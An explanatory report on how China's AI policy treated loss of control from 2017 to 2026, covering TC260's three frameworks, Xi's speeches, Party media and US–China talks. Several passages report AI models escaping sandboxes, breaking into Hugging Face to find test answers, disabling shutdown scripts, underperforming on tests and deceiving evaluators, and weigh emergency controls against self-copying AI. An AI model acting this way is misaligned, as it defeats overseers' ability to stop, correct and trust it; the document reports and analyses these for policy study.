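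In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on Concordia AI's research, Ng sorts the country's AI policy into layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. Leaders' speeches and Party decisions have more political weight than any of these, but speeches do not legally bind companies. Between 2017 and 2025, speeches and voluntary guidance mentioned loss of control, while the binding regulations dealt mostly with content.

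### "Safe, reliable and controllable"

In July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan (新一代人工智能发展规划), which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan called for "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) development of AI. According to the plan, AI might change employment, disrupt law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. Officials were to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. Hawking had told a Beijing conference three months earlier that the tools for controlling AI were inadequate, but the plan's list of risks did not include machines escaping control.

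Xi Jinping repeated the three adjectives on 31 October 2018, at the Politburo session where Gao Wen lectured, and asked officials to assess and prevent AI's potential risks to protect the people's interests and national security. Sheehan concludes from the context of such statements that the slogan was about national security and sovereign control over AI, and had little to do with whether the systems behaved safely. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* is more open to interpreting the slogan as a reference to loss of control, and finds a hint of that concern in an official's 2025 essay on the risks of new technology. The slogan is weak evidence either way, because officials kept the same three words while the technology they described changed greatly.

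The science ministry's expert committee went further in September 2021, in its ethical norms for AI. One of the six basic norms gives people the right to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction or stop a system at any time. It ends with the clause "ensure that AI is always under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). Most of the norm concerns an individual user's choices, a much milder context for human control than the one Gao and his co-authors described that year, when they wrote that after an intelligence explosion the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures.

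### Human control becomes the leadership's position

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi presented in October 2023, kept the Chinese wording of the clause on human control but applied it to developers. The same passage also asks them to make AI more explainable and predictable, and asks governments to test AI and grade it by risk. The user's right to stop the system had become a property that developers have to build into it, which is closer to what safety researchers mean by control.

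The Chinese original of the Initiative acknowledges that AI brings risks that are hard to foresee (难以预知), but it also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' social systems. Readers in China did not necessarily treat the clause on human control as the main point. The preface to *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk for industry by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, instead quotes a line on improving the "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" of AI, which is the 2017 slogan with fairness added.

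Two weeks later, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, represented China at Bletchley Park. The declaration China signed there lists "unintended issues of control" among the sources of serious harm. Sheehan cautions against reading too much into the signature. The declaration required nothing new of its signatories, and Chinese officials had often worried about being left out of international rule-making.

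In July 2024 the Third Plenum called for a system of AI safety supervision (建立人工智能安全监管制度). Sheehan infers from where the clause appears that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. A later official explainer referred to AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", all of which were already in the 2017 plan, so it gives no sign that the leadership's worries had changed. A People's Daily article came closer to Sheehan's reading, because it called for research into "frontier safety technology" and the safety and controllability of large general-purpose models.

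### Framework 1.0

On 9 September 2024, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) published its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). The committee was set up by the Standardization Administration and writes many of China's technical standards for AI under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. According to MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024), Gao Lin, a bureau director at the Cyberspace Administration, counted the framework among the government's "landmark achievements". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* describes it as the first such Chinese framework with substantial treatment of risks from the most advanced AI. The word *anquan* in the title can mean either safety or security, and translations differ. TC260's English version has "safety governance", while the state news agency Xinhua's report, *China releases security governance framework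 concerning AI* (2024), has "security governance".

The document lists 26 risks, ranging from biased training data to AI that helps non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. One is that "certain countries" may use export restrictions to cut off China's supply of chips and software. Another is generated content that threatens "ideological security". The last is that AI may become uncontrollable in future. It might acquire external resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from humans.

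TC260's English version says "there is a risk" of this. The Chinese uses the more guarded 不排除 ("cannot rule out"), and Reuters translates it that way in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Anyone comparing the official English texts of 2024 and 2025 might therefore think that the drafters had become more cautious in describing the scenario, but the Chinese was hedged from the start.

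A table at the end of the document matches every risk with technical countermeasures. The only countermeasure for uncontrollable AI is that systems in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, should have efficient emergency controls. The table lists the same measure for the risk that AI will upset the traditional social order. This measure would not apply to a model that a company was still training or using only in its own laboratory. The guideline that AI must remain under human control has a similar gap, since it is addressed to users in those sectors and not to developers.

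Other recommendations go further. TC260 wanted the authorities to register AI systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, much as the Ditchley signatories had asked a year earlier. It also wanted developers to find "effective and reliable alignment algorithms". Neither recommendation mentions loss of control, but both would help guard against it.

### From Davos to Shanghai

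Several Chinese leaders spoke about AI risk in the year between the two versions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that in January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, warned the World Economic Forum in Davos against unrestrained competition in AI. He was warning a foreign audience about a race between countries.

Xi's remarks on 25 April 2025 are better evidence of domestic priorities, because he was speaking to the Politburo. At its second study session on AI, he called the risks unprecedented (前所未遇) and asked for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In his 2018 speech, he had only asked officials to assess and prevent risks. The new terms are also used for floods and epidemics, which fits Sheehan's reading of the plenum clause. Xi still ended with the phrase "safe, reliable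 and controllable", and he did not say in the published summary what kind of emergency he expected.

Zheng Nanning (郑南宁), a computer scientist from Xi'an, lectured at that session. Three months later, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Zheng warned that AI that repeatedly improves itself could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI. Both scientists known to have lectured the Politburo on AI have written or spoken publicly about this danger. It is not publicly known whether either raised it with the Politburo.

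The conference also issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July. Its principles include "safe and controllable" (安全可控), and its safety section calls for risk testing, tiered management, traceability and measures against misuse. Concordia AI found the safety proposals detailed but could not tell how anyone would carry them out. The plan expands on the testing and grading provisions in Xi's 2023 Initiative much more than on its clause about human control.

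### Framework 2.0

The second version of the Framework came out on 15 September 2025. According to the Cyberspace Administration's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT/CC) organised AI institutions, research institutes and companies to draft the text under the regulator's guidance. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements, alongside leading laboratories, universities and the technical organisations closest to government. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, describes the Chinese government as the drafter and the research organisations, professional institutions and leading companies as its collaborators.

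Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a China Daily article, that the preface explains that AI had advanced "beyond expectation" in a year. The drafters were thinking of models that reason step by step before answering, and small open-source models that almost anyone can run. They also changed what they had written about loss of control.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2024) | Version 2.0 (September 2025) |
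|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | The fast development of AI | Sudden "leaps" in intelligence, beyond expectation |
| What the AI does | Acquires external resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks external power | The same four things |
| Where it leads | AI tries "to seize control from humans" | AI is "vying with humanity for control" |
| Governing principle | None specific to loss of control | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控) |
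| Countermeasures | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors | Circuit breakers and one-click control for extreme situations; human control at critical stages |

The middle of the passage hardly changed. Both versions list self-awareness between self-copying and power-seeking, which leaves the passage open to the old objection that machines cannot be conscious. But neither version makes self-awareness a condition for the other items, and an AI could gather resources and copy itself without it.

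If AI becomes dangerous gradually, officials can respond to early signs, but after a sudden leap they would have only the defences that already existed. The drafters also introduced a way of grading risks that doesn't fit this scenario very well. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it has five levels, from low to "extremely serious", and the grade depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and on what scale. A model that improved suddenly would keep its old grade until somebody assessed it again.

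The new principle commits the state to more than the leap does. Version 1.0 had four principles, which covered caution combined with support for innovation, quick adjustment to new risks, joining technology with management, and openness. Someone drafting a standard under them would not have had to consider loss of control. Now anyone who drafts a standard or a sector's rules can cite prevention as an agreed aim. Hong Yanqing (洪延青), a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, explained in a commentary that the principle is meant to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development. Wang Yingchun (王迎春), of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in a commentary on the regulator's website and saw its aim as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. However, the principle doesn't oblige any ministry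 to act by a given date or require any company to pass a test.

The countermeasures are the most practical addition. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control, so that people keep the final decision at critical stages. Circuit breakers and one-click control would let an operator halt a system in an emergency. They would work well against an agent that malfunctions inside a factory or a bank, but much less well against the AI in the Framework's own scenario. That AI has copied itself and acquired outside resources, so switching off one copy would leave the others running.

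The drafters also used "loss of control" for different things. Version 1.0 lists it among the real-world risks, where a system in transport or finance may fail through misuse or attack. Version 2.0 adds "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that terrorists could get it from a chatbot. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Fu Ying's centre, Tsinghua CISS, found no definition of 失控 for AI in the Chinese literature. It distinguishes cases where a machine stops following rules or human wishes from cases where people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A faulty self-driving car fits the first sense, but only the second comes close to an AI takeover. A new principle of "preventing loss of control" could therefore lead to stricter rules for cars and chemistry databases without anyone addressing superintelligence.

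### What a company has to obey

Both Frameworks are TC260 technical documents, which rank below national standards and are not law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists version 2.0 as non-binding guidance. Jiang writes in China Daily that the appendix "mandates" ultimate human control, but a developer who ignored the appendix would face no penalty under the Framework itself.

Sheehan and Singer think that China will turn such guidance into enforceable standards much faster than the United States, and some evidence supports this. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to put it into practice. Some standards for labelling AI-generated content took effect within the next nine months. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks.

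Some risks have been regulated faster than others. Version 1.0 recommended both labels for generated content and emergency controls for uncontrollable AI, but only the labels became a requirement in that time. Labelling was easier because regulators already had rules on deepfakes and engineers know how to attach a label, whereas nobody yet knows how to test reliably whether a model would seek power.

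Controls on political content have much stronger backing. *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), the standard with 2,000 test questions, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended, but companies follow it because they must file a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the public, and the regulator judges the filing by such standards. The binding 2023 regulation that requires this filing exempts research that a company does not offer to the public, so a model that escaped from a laboratory during training would not have been reviewed.

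In October 2025 China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. The article is binding and directs the state to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it puts no specific duty on developers and doesn't mention loss of control.

### Two readings of official "safety"

Sheehan and Singer read version 2.0 as a sign of growing concern about extreme risk in China's AI policy community. They point to the added detail on weapons and on loss of human control, and to Hong's statement that the document had brought existential risks "into policy considerations". They also judge that the Framework was meant mainly for a Chinese audience rather than for show abroad, though both versions came with an official English translation and the first was meant to implement Xi's international Initiative. Version 1.0 had already produced standards at home.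 The regulator released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity week, a week before the UN General Assembly, and took a different proposal to New York.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues that the Chinese state still uses "safety" mainly to mean political control. He was responding to the July 2025 Action Plan and does not discuss version 2.0. Citing the regulator's chatbot standards, he disputes Singer's claim that the December 2024 pledge by Chinese companies showed a "surprising consensus" with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophe. He adds that political control is itself a catastrophic risk, since AI could help an authoritarian government manage what its people know and think. If so, a Chinese model that is "safer" by official tests could make the world more dangerous.

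Other research supports Colville on the binding rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reviews the literature and finds that China's regulations have emphasised content safety over other risks, while catastrophic risk entered policy through non-binding documents. Sheehan and Singer largely agree. They call control of politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules and don't expect that to change. They also concede that nobody knows how the Party ranks the nearly 30 risks in version 2.0, and that the Party currently gives development more weight than risk.

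The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much can be inferred from a non-binding text. The text is some evidence of official attitudes, because the experts who write China's standards chose to add the passages on loss of control and the regulator let them publish, but it doesn't show that they consider the subject urgent. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that general AI could get out of control but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises the report). That ranking explains the pattern of rules better than indifference or alarm would. The ranking may not have lasted, as TC260 issued a third version of the Framework in September 2026 (listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*).

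The two meanings of safety also support each other more than Colville allows. Sheehan and Singer say the Party fears AI escaping human control "and therefore the party's". A government that insists on deciding what a chatbot may say about Taiwan has its own reasons to want to be able to shut down an AI that doesn't follow orders. The same desire for control makes it less likely to accept the independent audits that the scientists in Venice had asked for, because it would not control the auditors.

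## 2026: Party media warn of AI catastrophe and dismiss American warnings

The think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in late 2025 did so before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Between July and November 2026, Xi Jinping, the standards committee TC260 and a writer in Qiushi all raised the possibility of AI escaping human control. In the same months, the Foreign Ministry and the Global Times attacked an American executive who wanted to slow AI development because of that danger.

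### June: a production tool

In June, Yang Jianlei (杨建磊), a computer scientist at Beihang University in Beijing, took a calmer view in an essay in Red Flag Manuscripts (红旗文稿), a sister magazine of Qiushi. The essay also appeared on Qiushi's website, 求是网. Yang wrote that a large model is a statistical system that compresses a great deal of data, extracts regularities and uses them to predict new cases, and that AI is neither a mysterious "digital life" (数字生命) nor an all-powerful black box. Drawing on Marx's idea that tools of production measure how far an economy has developed, Yang concluded that AI is a new "production tool" (生产工具) with no independent consciousness, value judgement or moral responsibility.

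On this view, people who panic about machines replacing humans have misunderstood the technology, and if nobody corrects them the country may make a strategic misjudgement. The rest of the essay discusses China's advantages (cheap and plentiful electricity, a complete range of industries and huge amounts of data) and its dependence on foreign chips for training, which suggests the misjudgement Yang had in mind was that fear could make China miss its chance.

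Liu Feng and Yuan Wei had made much the same case before ChatGPT, and it has the same weakness. Yang also wrote that machines have developed from tools that carry out orders into agents that perceive and decide. Such a machine can do great harm by deciding badly, whether or not it is alive. Wang Xiaowei (王小伟), another contributor to the feature, was less comfortable, observing that people adopt new products before examining their risks, and that the more AI takes over human judgement, the more urgent it becomes to ask how people can remain in charge of their own lives.

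### July: Xi's questions and the paperclip maker

Xi gave the keynote speech at WAIC in Shanghai on 17 July, a year after Premier Li Qiang opened the same conference. He told the authorities to pay close attention to the risks within AI and those that follow from its use, and said that AI should "always remain under human control", as Reuters reported in The Straits Times. That clause had been in his Global AI Governance Initiative since 2023, but his four "questions of the times" (时代之问) were new. He asked how people should get along with machines that begin to think, how anyone can guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the gap between countries keeps growing.

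The last two are familiar from earlier Chinese documents. The first is odder, because people don't usually ask how to get along with a production tool. It may only be a speechwriter's phrase, and it doesn't commit Xi to any belief about machine minds. But officials then had to produce answers, and by September a government standards committee was describing its own work as a search for the correct answers.

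A week after the speech, 求是网 published Zhong Yan's commentary on who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. Zhong compared OpenAI's models to a pupil who climbs out of an exam room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. American internet users had called the break-in a rehearsal for *The Terminator*. Zhong preferred Bostrom's thought experiment about a very capable AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It uses up ever more material, land and energy until the Earth is a dead rock covered in paperclips. The AI bears people no malice but removes whatever stands in the way of its task.

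When Liu Liyuan asked Chinese scholars about the Terminator in 2015, the frightening case was a machine that became conscious and turned evil. In 2026 a Party website explained why a machine could be dangerous without being either. Zhong also argued that making every sentence an agent produces safe does not make the whole result safe, because the agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a path its designers never imagined. Zhong didn't say so, but by this argument such failures would escape China's most developed AI rules, which work sentence by sentence, with banks of test questions and lists of forbidden answers.

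Zhong contrasted Hinton's and Musk's forecasts with the view of Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, that people who expect AI to take over the world are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sided with what the commentary describes as a growing body of opinion that the risk is real. The commentary blamed American policy for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety, and criticised the European Union for regulating so strictly that it holds back innovation.

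An incident in August undermined this explanation. According to Reuters, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round a sandbox (an isolated testing environment) belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute. American models have been involved in more of these incidents, probably more because they are capable and closely watched than because of the political system they come from. Hugging Face also used a Chinese model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, to help investigate the July break-in, because American models with tighter restrictions were less useful for the forensic work.

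Zhong wrote that the answer was to speed up the governance of AI, and certainly not to refuse to develop or use it. He added that the world's leading companies should proceed with caution and fit their models with guardrails.

### September: the "Cold War script"

The Global Times report that Cowhig translated, published on 10 September, passed on the extinction warnings of three Anthropic researchers without attacking them. The newspaper's tone changed completely after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" two days later.

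Amodei argued that the industry has to slow itself down. He also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger" to America and everyone else, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). He therefore thought America could slow down only as far as its lead over China allowed. To protect that lead, he asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China, and to stop smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He also wanted a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of someone else's.

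On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would only hamper sound global governance of AI. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War script" disguised as a voice of reason. Trump was also unreceptive, writing the same day that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

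Some Americans took the Chinese replies as a refusal of any cooperation on safety. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) disagree in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, and the order of events supports their view. In June and July, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media reported this, but the government made no statement. Officials responded only when Amodei combined the proposal with export controls and a warning about the Communist Party, and then they wrote mostly about how he had described China. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei's essay also came out less than two weeks before a Trump–Xi summit with AI on the agenda, when the ministry was bound to comment on it.

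Two days later the Global Times extended the argument to Amodei's opponents. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quotes Chinese experts who think that both camps want to contain China and differ only about the method. This is partly true, because Amodei and Johnson both made the American lead a condition. But if slowing down and refusing to slow down both count as containment, no American position on the speed of AI could count as sincere.

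Chen Yixin (陈一新), the minister of state security, published his own essay on 13 September. He warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information systems, and called for stronger AI security across the board. Catherine Thorbecke, a columnist on Asian technology, notes in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that he did not mention human extinction. His greatest concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could undermine social stability, followed by cyberattacks that harvest sensitive data. A minister whose job is to catch spies and protect the Party would probably rank the dangers this way whatever he thought about superintelligence. Still, one of the most powerful officials to write about AI that year was using *anquan* in its older, political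 sense.

### Framework 3.0

A few hours after Guo's remark about fear-mongering, 新华网 reported that TC260 had issued a third version of its Framework at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. The notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration among the Framework's drafters.

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend (自加速态势), in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It adds that whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what people can foresee and control "needs attention and vigilance". Version 2.0, published a year earlier, had described a sudden leap in intelligence as something that might happen in the future.

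They also now treat part of the problem as present rather than future. Their list of technical defects in today's models includes invented facts and weak safeguards, along with acquiring system privileges and outside resources without permission, deceiving evaluators, hiding capabilities and refusing instructions. A boxed passage cites industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, models that recognised a test and deliberately underperformed, and one that broke out of its isolated environment into a real outside system to raise its test score. The last must be the Hugging Face case, though the drafters name no company. They conclude that such behaviour makes a system harder to control and interrupt, and its test results harder to trust.

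None of these examples depends on consciousness, whereas the earlier versions listed self-awareness among the dangers. The new examples are therefore a far better answer to the old objection that a machine without a mind cannot be dangerous.

The principles changed too. The one on preventing loss of control now begins with agents whose behaviour gets out of control and ends with Xi's clause on human control. Another tells the authorities to act promptly against risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展), in a list that also includes national security and the public interest. The drafters pledge to "actively study" shared guidelines for dealing with catastrophic risks. The longest appendix is about managing the risks of agents.

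The same opening paragraph makes the promotion of innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). Studying guidelines also falls far short of adopting them, and the Framework, like its predecessors, is not binding. The drafters kept the complaint that "certain countries" use export controls to cut off chips, software and tools, and they list this among AI's safety risks. The document therefore contains both the grievance that made Amodei's essay unacceptable in Beijing and the warning that would support half of his argument.

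In May the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies had already issued joint guidelines on AI agents. These ask developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and leave users the final say over agents' decisions. Reuters notes that China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic favours, though Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments.

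In the October column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) took the English version of the Framework as a sign that its drafters were aiming at Western readers. That may be partly true, but TC260 had also translated both earlier versions, and it launched the Framework at a domestic event.

### What the companies said

Eric Xu (徐直军), a rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that worried American developers. Thorbecke, citing a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that Chinese model makers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks". He acknowledged the need for a balance.

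Xu may be right that Chinese developers have seen fewer alarming incidents, but that is a poor reason to speed up, since it would mean a country has to build a dangerous system before it can take the danger seriously. Huawei also sells the chips that Chinese companies would use to speed up. And the gap may be smaller than Xu supposes. Moonshot's model had already escaped its sandbox, and Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress on AI that improves itself, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

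Liang Wenfeng (梁文锋), founder of DeepSeek, is one of many Chinese executives who have said very little about AI catastrophe. The nearest thing to a statement is a DeepSeek research paper he co-authored, which calls the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy". The word could describe careless mistakes as well as deception, so it is not evidence that Liang fears a takeover. It shows that a leading Chinese developer sees a problem with agents now, not only after catching up with competitors.

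Thorbecke, citing Bloomberg Intelligence, puts the number of large language models in China at nearly 1,000. With so many competitors, no single company has much reason to slow down. Party media could still discuss a slowdown, however. On 1 October, only two and a half weeks after the "Cold War script", the People's Daily's website reposted an article from Science and Technology Daily, prompted by OpenAI's decision to pause the training of its newest models. Its headline was the question of whether AI development needs to slow down, now that loss-of-control incidents are frequent.

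### The Qiushi essay

Qing Yuan's essay of 16 November, published on 求是网 and in the printed journal, is mostly about diplomacy. Its three parts cover the challenges of governing AI across borders, the failings of existing arrangements, and remedies. The first part includes a paragraph on risks that spread from country to country. It lists deepfakes, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, then ends with a passage on human survival, which Qing Yuan introduces as "more alarming" (更令人警惕的是).

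Qing Yuan makes three claims in that sentence, each more hedged than the last. The first is that frontier models "already" show signs of breaking away from human constraint (已有脱离人类约束的迹象). The second is that during an intelligence explosion AI "may" develop goals that differ from what people expect, and the third is that it "may even" create major risks that threaten human survival. The first claim is about 2026, and the cases in Framework 3.0 are good evidence for it. The other two repeat the standard argument of Bostrom and Zeng Yi without any supporting reasoning. A paragraph earlier, Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution and that conventional assessment cannot predict the limits of their abilities.

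Qing Yuan goes on to say that these risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone. Extinction is the last and strongest point in a case for the kind of international governance that China prefers. Qing Yuan wants the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up in Shanghai in 2026, to take the lead, and criticises unnamed countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs.

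There are four remedies:

1. Develop and share technical tools for tracing vulnerabilities, detecting deepfakes and assessing risk, so that governance keeps pace with innovation.
2. Build flexible rules that leave industry room to experiment but draw safety red lines that nobody may cross, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always stays under human control.
3. Help developing countries with computing power and training, and make different countries' rules more compatible.
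4. Start cooperation in less sensitive fields such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there.

Of the remedies, red lines address the danger most directly, but Qing Yuan doesn't say where to draw them, although the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 had already named five. The fourth remedy is sensible diplomacy for two governments that don't trust each other, but better flood forecasts will not reveal whether a model is hiding its abilities. This diplomacy also takes years, and Qing Yuan complains elsewhere in the essay that international negotiations are too slow for the technology.

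Qing Yuan's first remedy is to speed up governance so that technology stops outrunning it, without asking for a slowdown in AI. The closing lines compare AI to a "thousand-li horse" (千里马), a legendary horse that can cover hundreds of kilometres in a day, and say that people have to ride it well. Zhou Bowen's rule that safety should rise in step with capability is ambiguous in the same way, because neither author says whether AI would be slowed down or people would lose control of it if governance can't be made fast enough.

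Sheehan considered the essay a strong signal. A more cautious reading is that it may express only the journal's view, partly because Qiushi often prints essays that do not commit anyone to a position. The byline is weak evidence that the essay carries more weight than that. Red Flag Manuscripts gave Yang Jianlei's university and title, but "Qing Yuan" appears without a post or institution. Such names in the Chinese Party press are often pen names for groups of writers. If this one is, the essay is closer to an editorial than to one scholar's opinion. Nothing published so far settles the question. Either way, the passage on survival has less authority than the clause on human control, which is Xi's own.

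### Why accept the danger and refuse the slowdown?

Chinese officials could call Amodei's warning fear-mongering and publish a similar one on the same day because they were objecting to his proposed response to the danger. Amodei wanted the United States to keep China behind by restricting chips, then use the time gained to slow down safely. Editorials in the Global Times and China Daily described this as a plan to hold Chinese companies back and then write the global rules without them. The plan would be bad for China even if its officials fully accepted the danger. The United States would slow down only as much as its lead allowed, while China would lose access to chips and have no say over when the slowdown ended.

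Containment can't be the whole explanation, though. Zhong Yan rejected any halt to development seven weeks before Amodei's essay, and TC260 puts innovation first in a text that isn't responding to a foreign author. Even a slowdown that applied equally to both countries, without export controls, would have conflicted with the government's economic plans. Sheehan and Zhuang also found that Chinese specialists doubted a slowdown was feasible, a view that is common in the United States too. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang privately that they were increasingly concerned and interested in pacing as one possible response. Private remarks are hard to check, but people in that position have little to gain from inventing such concerns.

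The word "fear-mongering" also let the ministry reject the messenger without saying whether the danger was real, on a day when another part of the government was saying it might be.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments had agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI after Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argued for modest aims. He proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own reasons and the two share methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as evading a human operator. He thought binding agreements were probably not achievable for now. He also warned against letting China trade promises on safety for access to chips, because a government that takes precautions as a concession will take them half-heartedly.

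At the September summit Xi told Trump that AI must be kept under human control, and the two sides agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Thorbecke doubts that it will be much use. During the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon above the United States, the Pentagon called its Chinese counterparts on an existing line and they declined the call. Such a channel also helps only after something has gone wrong. She would rather have companies and researchers in both countries exchange information directly.

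The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump, who in September had wanted no guardrail but himself, now said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, added that the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese wording repeats what Xi had said in July and commits China to nothing further. Bessent's version would be a real commitment, but so far it rests only on his description of a conversation.

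## How Chinese and Western attitudes to AI catastrophe compare

By November 2026 the American and Chinese governments were both saying that people must keep control of AI. Their citizens seem to feel very differently from each other about the technology. In international polls, Chinese respondents are among the most enthusiastic and Americans among the most worried. But most of these polls ask about AI products, and someone can like a chatbot and still think a later system might destroy humanity. There is much less evidence on attitudes to catastrophe itself, and it shows a smaller and less certain gap.

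### Western warnings in Chinese

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examines how mainland Chinese media presented four Western essays that expect superintelligence within a few years. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, collected 61 Chinese sources, including news articles, WeChat posts and discussion threads. "Situational Awareness", by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, urges the United States to stay ahead through an AI version of the Manhattan Project. "Superintelligence Strategy", co-written by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence. "AI 2027" describes a race between the United States and China. Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology", from January 2026, sets out the dangers of powerful AI and possible defences.

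"AI 2027" and Amodei's essay were each covered by more than 20 of the Chinese sources, "Situational Awareness" by 13 and "Superintelligence Strategy" by only six. Most of these sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. Duff estimates a total readership of over a million for the two most popular essays and hundreds of thousands for the other two. The number of people may be lower, because one person can view several summaries, and even a million is a small share of China's internet users. Those readers may still be important. The best coverage came from AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), WeChat accounts that specialise in AI, and Duff thinks that contributors to such outlets may influence policymakers and staff at the leading Chinese developers.

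About 85 per cent of the sources took no position on the essays' claims. Duff calls the overall response serious and sympathetic, and some of it was. One user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu compared humanity to passengers in the back of a car discussing where to eat when the front has already gone over a cliff. But an editor can share an alarming essay to attract readers, without believing it. The neutral coverage is better evidence that Chinese outlets can report predictions of catastrophe without having to ridicule them than that they believe the predictions.

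Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned it. The share was 60 per cent for "AI 2027", whose plot depends on the race, and 18 per cent for Amodei's essay, which describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The financial news provider Wall Street News (华尔街见闻) translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph about the Party. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Duff thinks editors and contributors mostly censored themselves, since the originals are freely accessible in China and some sources discuss the rivalry openly. Readers may also find the technology more interesting than the geopolitics.

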